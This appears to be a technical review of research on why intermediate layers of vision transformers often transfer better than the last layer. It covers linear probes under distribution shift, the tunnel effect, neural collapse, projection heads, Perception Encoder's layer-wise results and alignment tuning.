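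In March, Odonnat and colleagues pointed to a simpler explanation. The four models with rising profiles were pretrained on data that included ImageNet, so ImageNet was the dataset least likely to reveal a problem in their last layers. The November results fit this explanation. On CIFAR-10, using the best location in the network improves DINOv2-L and DINOv3-L by 0.1 points each, which agrees with Skean and colleagues. On Quickdraw, it improves them by 8.4 and 7.0 points. The two groups disagree about which model families benefit from intermediate layers largely because they tested different data.

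If autoregressive training were the main reason that reading earlier layers helps, AIMv2 should gain the most in the November study. Reading AIMv2 at its best point removes 10.8% of errors, compared with 7.6% for DINOv3 and 12.1% for DINOv2, and the supervised ViTs gain more than all three. The test is imperfect because AIMv2 predicts with a separate decoder, which the probes never read. AIM might still have a peak that its successor, AIMv2, lacks.

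For language models, Odonnat and colleagues agree with Skean and colleagues that the middle layers are better. In nine models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, the best depth was generally between 50% and 70%, and choosing the layer helped more than choosing the module in all but one. Reading LN2 at 60% depth recovered 86% of the joint gain, far more than any fixed rule did for vision. All nine models were trained to predict the next word, so this half of the study can't separate the effect of autoregressive training from the effects of other features language models share. Skean and colleagues also tested BERT, which learns by filling in masked words, and report that intermediate layers did better across all the architectures they tried.

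## Why the last layers can lose what a new task needs

Odonnat and colleagues found that using an earlier layer instead of the last one helps more as transfer gets harder and as corruption gets worse, but their experiments don't show what happens to the information as it passes through the network. The main proposed mechanisms are the tunnel effect, neural collapse and specialization to the pretraining objective. Most of the evidence for them comes from convolutional networks trained on a single small dataset, so it matters whether each has also been observed in a vision transformer.

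### Probes trained with and without shifted images

Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, measured the loss under several kinds of distribution shift. ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data.) Each of their networks had learned one dataset, such as CIFAR-10, and the test used a changed version of that dataset with the same classes. They froze the network and trained a linear classifier on every layer. The experiment needs four sets of labelled images:

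- a training set, from which the network learned its weights
- a probe set, which trains the linear classifiers
- a validation set, which decides the layer and the training settings
- a test set

The validation and test images are always shifted. In the *few-shot* setting, the images used to train the probes are shifted too. In the *zero-shot* setting, the probes train on the network's original training data, and shifted images are used only to choose the layer. This setting is not strictly zero-shot, because choosing the layer still requires labelled shifted images. The baseline, *last-layer retraining*, trains the same kind of classifier on the features that feed the network's own classifier.

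| Kind of shift | Datasets | What changes at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | CMNIST (coloured handwritten digits) | Colour predicted the label in training and no longer does |
| Subpopulation | Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiCelebA | The proportions of groups, such as blond men among the faces in CelebA |
| Input noise | CIFAR-10C, CIFAR-100C | Noise, blur and other damage to the images |
| Style | ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, Cue-Conflict, Silhouette | The look of the pictures |

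For the subpopulation shifts, Uselis and Oh report accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. The table below gives the gain, in percentage points, of the best earlier layer over last-layer retraining when the probes had plenty of shifted images to train on.

| Dataset | ResNet | ViT |
|---|---|---|
| CMNIST | 16.8 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10C | 6.3 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-100C | 1.6 | −0.2 |
| MultiCelebA | 6.3 | not reported |

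These gains are upper bounds, because the test images were used to choose the layer. The gain could be negative (−0.2) only because the search left out the last layer. In another comparison, the layer was chosen without the test images, and the gain was 3.2 points on MultiCelebA, 1.1 on CelebA and 0.1 on Waterbirds. Earlier layers helped more when few shifted images were available for training. With at most 3% of them, the gain on MultiCelebA was 27 points.

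The zero-shot gains were larger on the subpopulation shifts. Worst-group accuracy rose from 79.4% to 87.1% on Waterbirds, from 56.0% to 82.0% on CelebA and from 20.8% to 46.0% on MultiCelebA, all with ResNets. On CIFAR-100C, the gain was about 3 points for a ResNet-18 and 1 for a ViT. On the ImageNet variants, the gain was about 2 points for the silhouettes and the images with conflicting cues, and less than 1 for the other two.

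Waterbirds shows why the two settings should be considered separately. Its training photographs mostly show waterbirds over water and landbirds over land. With shifted examples to learn from, probes on the last two layers of a ResNet-50 reached 94.0% and 93.9%, so the last layer had lost almost nothing needed to recognise the birds. Without such examples, the probes reached 86.7% and 79.4%. The last layer's probe, trained only on the skewed data, relied on the wrong part of the information in that layer.

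In the ResNets, layer 7 is the last group of residual blocks, and layer 8 only averages layer 7's output over the image grid. The probes read layer 7 before this averaging, so almost all of the zero-shot gain on Waterbirds comes from skipping the average. Depth does matter on CIFAR-10C, where a ResNet-18 scored 75.3% at layer 6, 70.4% at layer 7 and 69.9% at layer 8. Layer 6 has eight times as many features as layer 8, but it still led by 4.7 points when Uselis and Oh compressed every layer to 512 numbers.

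### A score for sensitivity to shift

Uselis and Oh suggest that earlier layers transfer better because shift moves their features less. To test this, they take the images of one group, such as blond men, and compute the mean squared distance $D$ between pairs of feature vectors at layer $\ell$:

$$\mathrm{sens}_\ell = \left|\,1 - \frac{D_\ell(\text{train},\text{test})}{D_\ell(\text{train},\text{train})}\right|.$$

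A score of zero means that the test images are as far from the training images as the training images are from one another. On CelebA and MultiCelebA, rare groups scored much higher at the last layer than at intermediate ones.

The formula is easier to interpret after some algebra. Let $V_{\text{train}}$ and $V_{\text{test}}$ be the spread of each set around its own centre (the mean squared distance from it), and $\Delta$ the distance between the two centres. Then $D(\text{train},\text{test}) = V_{\text{train}} + V_{\text{test}} + \Delta^2$ and $D(\text{train},\text{train}) = 2V_{\text{train}}$, so

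$$\mathrm{sens} = \frac{\left|\,V_{\text{test}} - V_{\text{train}} + \Delta^2\,\right|}{2\,V_{\text{train}}}.$$

The score rises whenever a layer packs the training images tightly together, even if the test images have not moved. A subpopulation shift changes how common each group is but should leave the images within each group largely unchanged. Comparing training and test images from the same group therefore mostly measures overfitting, meaning how differently the network treats images it was trained on and images it wasn't. That fits another of their suggestions, that the last layer memorises rare training examples.

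Corrupted images provide better evidence because the images themselves change. Uselis and Oh compared the distribution of each feature on clean and corrupted CIFAR images. The two distributions generally differed less at intermediate layers than at the last layer, and layers where they differed more had lower accuracy.

### The tunnel effect

In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) propose that a sufficiently large network divides into two parts during training. The lower part, the *extractor*, makes the classes linearly separable. The upper part, the *tunnel*, compresses the features and adds little accuracy.

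Linear probes on each layer of VGG-19, a plain 19-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, reached 95% of the network's final accuracy by layer 7. Over the remaining layers, the *numerical rank* of the features (the number of directions whose variance exceeds a thousandth of the largest) fell to about ten, the number of classes. Images of the same class moved closer together, and the centres of different classes moved apart.

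They then trained new probes on the same frozen network for ten classes from CIFAR-100. Accuracy usually peaked at the last layer before the tunnel and fell inside it, along with the rank. A network that has reduced every picture to one of ten categories keeps little of the information needed to tell ten other categories apart.

The tunnel's length seems to depend on the network's depth and the number of classes, but not on the number of images. In fully connected networks of different depths, the tunnel always began at the fourth layer, so extra layers only lengthened it. VGG-19 needed the same number of layers for CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, which both have ten classes, even though CINIC-10 has several times as many images. It needed slightly more for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

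Masarczyk and colleagues used fully connected networks, VGGs and ResNets on 32-pixel images, and no transformers. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, trained 64 networks of their own, including small ViTs, and also probed eight published ones. They measured the tunnel by the share of the best layer's accuracy that the last layer before the classifier retains:

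$$r = 100 \times \frac{\text{accuracy at the last layer}}{\text{accuracy at the best layer}}.$$

The table gives this share for five published networks, averaged over eight new tasks and for Aircraft alone.

| Network | Average retained (%) | Aircraft (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, supervised | 96.2 | 87.3 |
| ViT-B, DINO | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| ViT-B, MAE | 97.9 | 100.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B, supervised | 95.9 | 90.0 |
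| ResNet-50, supervised | 82.0 | 37.3 |

Harun and colleagues conclude that widely used ImageNet backbones, except ResNet-50, have no tunnel. The self-supervised networks in this comparison had also been fine-tuned on ImageNet labels, so the table gives little evidence about DINO or MAE as most people use them. ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, retains about as much as the supervised ViT-B, so the difference from ResNet-50 is probably due more to training than to the type of architecture. Across the 64 networks they trained, whether a network was convolutional or a transformer mattered least of all the variables tested.

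Transformers can form tunnels under poor training conditions. A small ViT, trained from scratch on 100 ImageNet classes at 224 pixels, retained 55.3% of its best accuracy without augmentation and 93.1% with random crops and flips. The number of classes mattered even more. In VGG-type networks, the retained share rose from 35.8% after training on CIFAR-10 to 73.4% after CIFAR-100. Harun and colleagues therefore revise the hypothesis and propose that the extractor grows with the diversity of the training data and, with enough diversity, takes up the whole network.

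This seems to contradict the gains that Odonnat and colleagues measured, but much of the disagreement is about what counts as a large loss. On Harun's scale, a tunnel is negligible when the last layer retains at least 95%. By the same measure, with every module in the search, the last layer in the November study retains an average of 94% for the supervised ViT-L and 97% for DINOv2-L, close to Harun's figures. On Quickdraw, DINOv2-L retains 88%, which would be a medium tunnel on Harun's scale. An average over tasks close to ImageNet can hide a substantial loss on one distant task.

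Despite the name "tunnel", the upper layers do more than pass their input through unchanged. When Masarczyk and colleagues reset VGG-19's tunnel to its weights from before training, accuracy fell considerably. Harun and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on 50 ImageNet classes and then on 50 others, and swapped the upper layers between the versions from the two stages. With 32-pixel images, accuracy on the first 50 classes fell from 64.0% to 37.6%, so those layers had learned something specific to their classes.

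### Neural collapse

Three years before the tunnel paper, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, described an extreme form of compression at the last layer. They trained VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks on seven image datasets and kept going long after the training error had reached zero. Let $\mu_c$ be the average last-layer feature vector of class $c$, $\mu_G$ the average over all classes, and $C$ the number of classes. As training continued, the features approached four properties:

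- The covariance of the features within each class shrinks towards zero, so every training image of a class lands on nearly the same point $\mu_c$.
- The vectors $\mu_c - \mu_G$ become equally long, and the cosine of the angle between any two of them approaches $-1/(C-1)$. With ten classes that is about −0.11, and no arrangement of ten equally separated directions can be further apart.
- The weights of the network's classifier line up with these vectors.
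- The classifier's decision becomes the choice of the nearest $\mu_c$.

The first property affects transfer most directly. Suppose that the pretraining labels include "airliner" and that collapse is complete. A Boeing 737 and an Airbus A320 would then have identical features in the collapsed layer, and no probe of any kind could separate them. An incomplete collapse would leave a small difference between their features.

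Papyan and colleagues measured collapse on training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 did not collapse in the same way on test images. It also reports that in several settings, including transfer to other tasks, stronger collapse on the training data went with worse test results. This supports a link between collapse and worse transfer, although the extreme case above requires collapse on new images.

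Uselis and Oh followed collapse through the layers of a ResNet-18, using a ratio of spread to separation. For classes $i$ and $j$ it is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}_i + \mathrm{Var}_j}{2\,\lVert\mu_i - \mu_j\rVert^2},$$

averaged over all pairs, and lower values mean more collapse. The ratio was lowest at the last layer for clean and for corrupted CIFAR images. Yet a linear probe for the corrupted images did better at layer 6 than at layer 8, so compact classes on average don't guarantee that a probe can assign the difficult images correctly. Uselis and Oh contrast this with earlier work on networks pretrained on ImageNet, in which the most collapsed layer depended on the new task.

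Papyan and colleagues trained no transformers. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) extends the theory to them, but a result about the optimum does not show how close a given training run gets to it. The supervised ViTs in this literature cannot develop one part of the pattern, in which all classes point in equally separated directions. That geometry, as Papyan and colleagues define it, needs at least as many features as classes, and ImageNet-21k has 21,000 classes, far more than any of these ViTs has features. Images of the same class could still draw together.

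Self-supervised networks have no class labels for their features to collapse onto. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) proposes a weaker condition for them, in which variation within a class needs to shrink only along the directions that separate the classes. If so, a network could suit a task with few labelled examples and still keep plenty of other detail.

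### Removing the projection head

Self-supervised training usually puts a small extra network, the *projection head*, on top of the backbone and applies the loss to the head's output. Users discard the head after training. *Guillotine Regularization* (Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect of this with linear probes on the backbone and on each of the head's three layers. For ImageNet classification with a ResNet-50, the backbone's output beat the head's output by as much as 30 points. With a ViT-B, the difference between layers reached 20 points. In supervised networks with the same kind of head, the last layer was best.

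The training loss explains much of this. SimCLR, one of the tested methods, makes two altered copies of each image by cropping, changing colours and blurring, and trains the network to give both copies similar outputs. This pushes the output to ignore colour, although a new task may depend on it.

Bordes and colleagues showed that the best layer to probe depends on the training objective. They used rendered scenes in which they controlled the object's rotation, the floor's colour, and the spotlight's colour and position. In a network trained to predict rotation, linear probes predicted rotation most accurately from the last layer, but predicted the spotlight's position best from three to five layers earlier. In a network trained with SimCLR, all these properties were easiest to predict before the head.

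A second experiment comes close to the test that InCA's comparison of aircraft and birds lacked. A ResNet-50 with a head was trained on 250 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, then probed on those classes and on six random sets of 250 others. Probes for the trained classes worked best at the end of the head, while probes for all six other sets worked best at an earlier layer. All the pictures were ordinary ImageNet photographs, so the difference in the best layer must come from the labels used in training.

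The best evidence on cause comes from changing the pretraining task and keeping everything else. SimCLR needs pairs of images that should get similar outputs, and Bordes and colleagues defined those pairs in different ways:

- With the usual altered copies of one image, the backbone gave better ImageNet accuracy than the head.
- When pairs were nearest neighbours according to another pretrained network, the head's disadvantage shrank on several tasks.
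- With pairs drawn from the same ImageNet class, the head's output beat the backbone on ImageNet.

The network and the form of the loss stayed the same, so the change in which layer worked best must have come from how well pretraining matched the new task. However, the experiments that tested this cause used ResNets, and only the gap itself was also found in a ViT-B.

The result also affects how to read layer profiles of published networks. When DINOv2 was trained, a head of several layers separated the last block from the loss, and the released model omits that head. In a supervised ViT, only a small classifier separates the last block from the loss. This may partly explain why Odonnat and colleagues found the largest gains in supervised ViTs, although those models also had the least pretraining.

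### Discarded, or only harder to read

All these mechanisms predict a lower probe score at the last layer, but neither the score alone nor the numerical rank shows whether a feature is gone. Masarczyk and colleagues set their rank threshold at 1/1,000 of the strongest direction's variance, so a direction just below it still has about 1/32 of the strongest direction's standard deviation. A linear probe can read that direction with a weight 32 times as large. But most probes include a penalty on squared weights, which is then about 1,000 times as large for that weight, so a regularized probe may ignore a feature that is intact.

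A stronger probe can help tell the cases apart. If it closes the gap between the last layer and an earlier one, the last layer still held the feature. Uselis and Oh tested this on CIFAR-10C by replacing the linear probe with an MLP with one hidden layer of 512 units. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Layer read | ResNet-18, linear | ResNet-18, MLP | ViT, linear | ViT, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
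| Third from last | 75.7 | 75.7 | 75.2 | 77.1 |
| Second from last | 70.8 | 71.3 | 76.0 | 77.1 |
| Last | 70.3 | 71.0 | 74.7 | 74.5 |

The MLP barely helped at the last layer of either network. On the ViT, it widened the gap between the last two layers from 1.3 to 2.6 points. Some information useful for corrupted images was therefore either lost from the last layer's vector or in a form that this MLP could not learn to use from the available examples. Both networks were small and trained on CIFAR-10, the setting where a tunnel is most likely.

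Bordes and colleagues tested layers differently, using a generative model that draws new images from a layer's vector. It drew dogs of the same breed as the original from the backbone of a SimCLR network, but dogs of other breeds from the last layers of the head. When class labels defined the pairs used to train the network, the images kept the breed at every layer. The generative model was trained on ImageNet, and its training rewarded using whatever the vector contained, so the breed was probably lost, or nearly so, in the SimCLR head.

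Large pretrained ViTs give mixed evidence on whether the last layers lose what a task needs. At the last layer of ViT-L, averaging hid flower and pet features, but cross-attention adapters could still use them, so the features were only harder to read. Late layers can also make an average harder to interpret by using a few patch tokens for image-wide information, as the next section covers. On Aircraft, though, the adapters also did clearly worse at the last layer, so averaging cannot be the only reason. Either the network had dropped some of the detail that separates aircraft variants, or its last blocks had mixed it with other features in a way that a single attention step and a linear classifier could not undo.

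## Perception Encoder: different tasks peak at different layers

Most of the tasks so far have been classification, which gives one label to a whole image. Other tasks need an answer for each part of the image, such as the outline of every object, the depth at each pixel or the words on a sign. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a 50-block network by matching images with captions, as CLIP does, and tested its layers on all these kinds of task. The best layer changed from task to task and was usually well before the last.

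### One network and five readers

Meta's largest Perception Encoder has 1.9 billion parameters. It cuts a 448-pixel image into 14-pixel patches, which gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 tokens of 1,536 numbers each. It has no CLS token. Instead, an extra attention block after block 50 pools the patch tokens into one vector, much as an attentive probe does, and the caption-matching loss is computed from that vector. Meta trained it on 5.4 billion image–caption pairs, then briefly on 22 million captioned videos.

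Bolya and colleagues compared its frozen layers with those of AIMv2-3B (24 blocks) and DINOv2-g (40 blocks). Each task had its own reader:

- Classification: a new transformer block that pools the tokens by cross-attention.
- Visual questions, captions and grounding (finding the object that a phrase describes): a small projector that feeds the tokens to a language model. Both the projector and the language model train.
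- Object detection: a detector called Mask R-CNN, trained on the frozen features.
- Depth: a decoder called DPT, which turns patch tokens into a map of distances.
- Tracking: no training. The first video frame comes with the outline of each object. Every patch in a later frame then takes its label from the most similar patches in the previous seven frames, where similarity is the cosine between two patch vectors.

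These readers differ greatly in power. The tracker has no trainable parameters, while the reader for visual questions has billions, more than the vision network itself.

### Where each task peaked

Question answering worked best from layer 47, detection and depth from about layer 40, and tracking from layer 32. Bolya and colleagues call the grounding results from the last layer "abysmal". Performance declined less towards the output on tasks closer to caption matching. At their best layers, Perception Encoder's features came close to AIMv2 on language tasks and to DINOv2 on spatial tasks, which are those networks' respective strengths. A language model trained on the features still did better with layer 47 than with layer 50, so a weak reader cannot explain the decline on language tasks.

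The plots behind these comparisons rescale each task so that the best score among the three networks is at the top and the worst is at the bottom, which can make small differences look as large as big ones. Unscaled scores are available for tracking, depth and segmentation. Segmentation assigns a category to every pixel, and here it used a small trained layer. Each table cell gives the score at the best layer, then at the last layer, with the number of the best layer in brackets. Higher scores are better except for depth, where the score is an error.

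| Network (blocks) | Tracking | Segmentation | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L (24) | 39.4, 37.1 (17) | 39.4, 38.3 (19) | 0.366, 0.397 (19) |
| SigLIP, 0.4B parameters (27) | 48.7, 36.3 (16) | 40.1, 38.3 (22) | 0.339, 0.369 (21) |
| SigLIP 2, 0.4B (27) | 51.4, 45.3 (15) | 44.0, 42.9 (24) | 0.306, 0.329 (25) |
| SigLIP 2, 1.1B (40) | 43.5, 38.8 (32) | 42.1, 41.3 (34) | 0.302, 0.324 (34) |
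| AIMv2-3B (24) | 54.7, 29.3 (13) | 41.6, 31.9 (20) | 0.311, 0.326 (16) |
| DINOv2-L (24) | 58.7, 58.2 (23) | 47.3, 47.3 (24) | 0.297, 0.308 (23) |
| DINOv2-g (40) | 58.5, 58.5 (40) | 48.7, 48.4 (37) | 0.279, 0.290 (27) |
| Perception Encoder (50) | 56.8, 42.8 (32) | 41.5, 38.6 (44) | 0.249, 0.309 (39) |

In all six networks that learned from text, tracking peaked earlier than segmentation and depth estimation. The tracking peak ranged from 54% of the way through the network in AIMv2 to 80% in the larger SigLIP 2. This partly supports Dukler and colleagues' claim that a task prefers about the same region in every network, because the order of the tasks carries over better than their positions. DINOv2 is an exception, with tracking best at or next to the last layer. Its training loss acts on individual patches at the output, so the last layer has to keep them distinct.

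The best layers were again chosen on the evaluation data, which inflates small gains. The depth scores are also noisy, because the dataset is small and Bolya and colleagues kept the lowest validation loss from 20 epochs for every model. A difference of 0.01 in depth error means little, but Perception Encoder's error drops by about a fifth, from 0.309 to 0.249.

### Global tokens from layer 33

To find out why tracking peaks at layer 32, Bolya and colleagues plotted the attention weights of layers 30 to 34. Up to layer 32, each token attended mostly to its own surroundings. At layer 33, every token in the image abruptly began attending to several tokens in the background. These *global tokens* are patch tokens that the network uses to collect information about the whole image. Bolya and colleagues treat layers 33 to 50 as an 18-layer decoder that gathers global information for the caption-matching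 loss. They cite earlier work that found global tokens in all modern vision transformers above the Large size.

A small calculation shows how this can ruin tracking and leave other tasks unharmed. Write the vector of patch $i$ as $x_i = p_i + \gamma_i g$, where $p_i$ describes the patch, $g$ is a direction for image-wide information and $\gamma_i$ is the amount of it in this token. Let $p_i$ and $g$ have length 1 and be perpendicular. Then

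$$\cos(x_i, x_j) = \frac{p_i \cdot p_j + \gamma_i \gamma_j}{\sqrt{(1+\gamma_i^2)(1+\gamma_j^2)}}.$$

Suppose a patch on a dog has $\gamma = 2$. In the previous frame, the matching patch on the dog has $p_i \cdot p_j = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0$, and a patch of wall has $p_i \cdot p_j = 0.3$ and $\gamma = 2$. The cosine is $0.8/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.36$ with the dog and $4.3/5 = 0.86$ with the wall, so the tracker copies the wall's label. A trained linear reader can give the direction $g$ a weight of zero and use $p_i$ as before, or use $g$ as well if knowing the kind of scene helps with the task.

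The real case may be worse than the calculated one, because a global token can lose the description of its own patch, and then no reader can recover it from that token. But the calculation fits the measured peaks. Tracking works best just before the global tokens appear, while detection, depth and question answering, which all have trained readers, work best well after.

The evidence so far is a match between two layer numbers. *DINOv3* includes a more direct comparison for trained readers. It compares a 7-billion-parameter network with and without four *register tokens*, extra tokens that belong to no patch and can hold image-wide information. Without the register tokens, some patch tokens had abnormally long vectors, and adding the register tokens removed these outliers. Linear classification on ImageNet went from 86.4% to 86.6%, and linear segmentation from 53.2 to 53.0, so the outliers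 had little effect on the trained readers. The average of the patch tokens is more sensitive to outliers, because a few very long vectors can make up much of it.

### Training changes that raised the best layer

Perception Encoder's middle layers do very well on spatial tasks, even though its loss only compares whole images with captions. To find out why, Bolya and colleagues froze the networks they had kept from developing the training recipe on a smaller ViT-L/14, and trained a detector on every second layer. They had added changes to the recipe one at a time, and every step used the same 2.3 billion image–caption pairs and about the same amount of computation.

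The table shows the effect on detection alongside the accuracy of *zero-shot* classification on ImageNet, in which the network itself picks the class whose description best matches the image. Each row adds a change to those in the rows above it.

| Change to the training | Zero-shot ImageNet (%) | Detection from the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe (close to CLIP) | 78.9 | |
| Image resolution rises in stages | 78.9 | large gain, best layer moves deeper |
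| Larger batches, more samples | 79.5 | no gain |
| Different optimizer, higher learning rate | 79.9 | no gain |
| Last stage at 336 pixels | 80.4 | gain |
| Rotary position encoding | 80.7 | gain |
| Attention pooling at the top | 81.0 | best layer moves deeper, whole curve changes shape |
| Stronger image augmentation | 81.1 | large gain |

Together, the changes raised detection from the best layer by almost 10 points of average precision, the standard detection score. The changes that helped the training objective were often not the ones that helped detection. Larger batches and the new optimizer improved the fit to the caption-matching loss and raised ImageNet accuracy, but did not improve detection. Raising the resolution in stages did not change ImageNet accuracy but had one of the largest effects on detection. Bolya and colleagues suggest that caption matching encourages a network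 to rely on global tokens at fixed places in the image, and that changing the resolution prevents this because the places keep moving, but they did not test this explanation separately.

Attention pooling moved the best layer deeper, probably because a pooling block after the last layer can do some of the work of collecting the image's content into one vector, which the earlier blocks have to do themselves when the model uses a CLS token. Those blocks can then keep spatial features for longer. Even so, the best layer of the final ViT-L was six blocks from the end, and detection from the last layer stopped improving after the change to staged resolution.

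In this experiment, the best layer moved when the training recipe changed, even though the task, training images and network size stayed the same. This suggests that the task alone does not determine the best layer. The changes were cumulative, and each step was apparently a single training run, so the contribution of any one change is less certain than the overall shift.

The new recipe also let the best layer keep improving at detection as the network grew to 1.9 billion parameters, whereas with the original recipe it stopped improving at the Large size. However, the 1.9-billion-parameter network had a different training schedule. The last layer barely improved with size under either recipe. Bolya and colleagues think that earlier studies tested only the last layer and so wrongly concluded that caption matching does not scale for detection.

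### Language alignment

Features in the middle of a network are inconvenient because each user has to find the right layer. *Alignment tuning* is a further, much shorter training stage that brings them to the output. For language tasks, Bolya and colleagues connected the vision network to a Llama 3 language model through a small projector. They trained the projector alone on one million image–text pairs, then all the parts on 70 million samples of photographs, documents, charts and videos, using the usual language-model loss for predicting the next word. Afterwards they removed the language model and kept the vision network.

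They had to decide which layer the projector should read. In trial runs on 20 million samples, with a frozen language model of 3 billion parameters, they tried three:

| Layer read | Average | Text, charts and documents | Captions | Visual questions | Video questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 76.9 | 65.5 | 112.8 | 75.4 | 53.9 |
| 47 | 78.1 | 65.9 | 115.7 | 76.6 | 54.1 |
| 50 (last) | 75.9 | 56.6 | 116.7 | 76.5 | 53.7 |

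The average is the plain mean of the four groups. Caption scores measure overlap with human captions and can exceed 100. Layer 47 beats layer 50, the last layer, by 2.2 points on average, entirely because it scores 9.3 points higher on reading text in images. The last three blocks hardly lower the scores on the other groups, and the last layer was best on captions, the task closest to the original training.

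These runs trained the vision network, and the version that read layer 50 had three more trainable blocks than the version that read layer 47. It still did worse, so 20 million samples were not enough to undo those blocks' effect on text. The final version discards the three blocks. With added regularization, a trainable language model and all 70 million samples, the average rose to 82.2.

To see whether the features had moved, Bolya and colleagues trained new language models on the layers of the tuned network. The last layer was now the best for every group of tasks. Grounding also improved greatly, although the 70 million samples contained no grounding examples. They conclude that the tuning had brought existing grounding features to the output.

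The grounding result is good evidence that the features were already present in the original network but not output, because the tuning had no examples to learn the task from. On text, the tuned network beat even the best layer of the original, by 72.4 to 60.8 in a comparison with an 8-billion-parameter Llama, so the tuning improved the features as well as moving them.

The choice of language model still affects the comparison at this scale. With that Llama model, the original Perception Encoder beat AIMv2-3B by 12 points on text questions (60.8 against 48.9). With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, AIMv2-3B was ahead by 1 point (66.0 against 64.8). The tuned network scored about the same with both (72.4 and 72.9), although it was tuned only with Llama.

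### Spatial alignment

Spatial tasks have no shared model, such as a language model, that takes the network's features as input, and the best layers for these tasks are far apart. Bolya and colleagues therefore tuned a second copy of the network with two frozen teachers instead.

One teacher is the original network itself. For each token, the student's last layer learns to produce a vector that points in the same direction as the original network's vector at layer 41. This alone would be nearly trivial, because blocks 42 to 50 could learn to add nothing to the residual stream, so training also hides 75% of the patches from the student and randomly skips parts of its blocks. According to the paper, the choice of layer 41 was fairly arbitrary, and any layer around 40 should work.

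The other teacher supplies locality. SAM 2.1 is a model that outlines the object at any point a user clicks. Bolya and colleagues gave it a grid of 32 × 32 points, so each location in the image gets 1,024 numbers, one for each point's outline. These numbers make up a vector $m_i$ for location $i$. Two locations on the same object have similar vectors. With $s_i$ for the student's last-layer tokens, the loss compares the similarity of every pair:

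$$L_{\text{loc}} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\left(\cos(s_i, s_j) - e^{20(\cos(m_i, m_j) - 1)}\right)^2.$$

The exponential makes the target fall sharply as a pair's cosine decreases, from 1 at a cosine of 1 to $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$ at 0.9. Bolya and colleagues used SAM's outlines rather than its internal features because SAM also has global tokens.

The full tuning took 300 million samples, a small fraction of the 86 billion in the original image training. These are its results beside those of the original network:

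| Layer read | Tracking | Segmentation | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, last layer | 42.8 | 38.6 | 0.309 |
| Original, best layer for each task | 56.8 | 41.5 | 0.249 |
| Tuned, last layer | 61.5 | 48.9 | 0.275 |

Tuning with one teacher at a time separates their effects. With only the network's own layer 41 as a target, the last layer did well on detection, depth and segmentation but fell short on tracking. Because the target came from the network itself and no labels were involved, the last layer gained essentially what layer 41 already had. This is the clearest evidence in the paper for its subtitle's claim that the best features are not at the output. With only SAM as a teacher, tracking improved greatly but every other task got worse, because SAM's outlines contain no information about what an object is. Combining the two teachers gave the best results overall, although the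 combined version tracked less well than the SAM-only version.

The table also shows that tuning changes how useful the features are, not only which layer holds them. Segmentation from the tuned last layer beats every layer of the original by at least 7 points. Depth estimation got worse, with the lowest error rising from 0.249 at layer 39 of the original to 0.262 at block 46 of the tuned network. Tuning made some of the depth information at layer 39 less usable to a DPT decoder.

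### The smaller decline in DINOv3

DINOv3 has a much flatter profile than Perception Encoder, since even its tasks that peak around layer 32 do almost as well at the last layer. *DINOv3* uses linear readers for classification, segmentation and depth, and direct feature matching for tracking and 3D correspondence. Classification and segmentation improved smoothly up to the last layer, so the paper's main classification results come from a linear classifier on that layer's CLS token.

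A loss on the output patches probably explains much of the difference. DINOv3 shares a patch loss with DINOv2 and adds a stage called Gram anchoring, which keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier checkpoint. Gram anchoring resembles the SAM loss above but is applied during pretraining. Tracking depends on these similarities, and Perception Encoder had no such loss until its spatial tuning.

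*DINOv3* also reports that a few feature dimensions in its 7B network take extremely large values in every patch of every image, and that these values grow with depth. The network's final normalization shrinks them, but its parameters fit the last layer, and applying it to earlier layers lowered some scores. Rescaling each feature with batch normalization solved the problem. Without such rescaling, a layer profile could make the earlier layers look worse than they are. Odonnat and colleagues rescaled every feature before fitting their probes, so this should not have affected their results.

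Two studies of the DINO family reach different conclusions about which layer is best for depth estimation. *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention* (2026) probed a frozen DINOv2 and found that surface normals (the direction each surface faces) were predicted best from layer 18, depth from layer 21 and segmentation from layer 24. Surface normals also peaked in the earlier layers of MAE and iBOT, another self-supervised method. *Last-Layer-Centric Feature Recombination* (2026) reports that depth becomes steadily easier to predict up to the last layer of the 24-block DINOv3-L.

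The second study's method makes its result hard to compare with the others. The study fitted a separate linear regression to each of 100 indoor photographs, using all 1,024 features to predict that photograph's depth map. The score measures how well some linear rule fits depth within one image, but a depth estimator needs one rule that works for all images. A layer could score well in this study and still do badly with a single shared rule. The study also used a different network, DINOv3-L, which learned by copying the 7B model's output, and this could favour its own last layer.

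### Shallower CLIP layers in multimodal language models

A multimodal language model usually connects a frozen vision network to a language model through a projector, a small network that turns visual tokens into vectors the language model can process. Here, "the reader" means the projector and language model together. The widely copied LLaVA family takes its visual tokens from CLIP's second-to-last layer for every question. Chen, Lin and colleagues tested this convention in *Multimodal Language Models See Better When They Look Shallower* (2025) by training a complete model for each of the 24 layers of CLIP's ViT-L/14. The figures here are from the paper's first version, *Rethinking Visual Layer Selection in Multimodal LLMs*.

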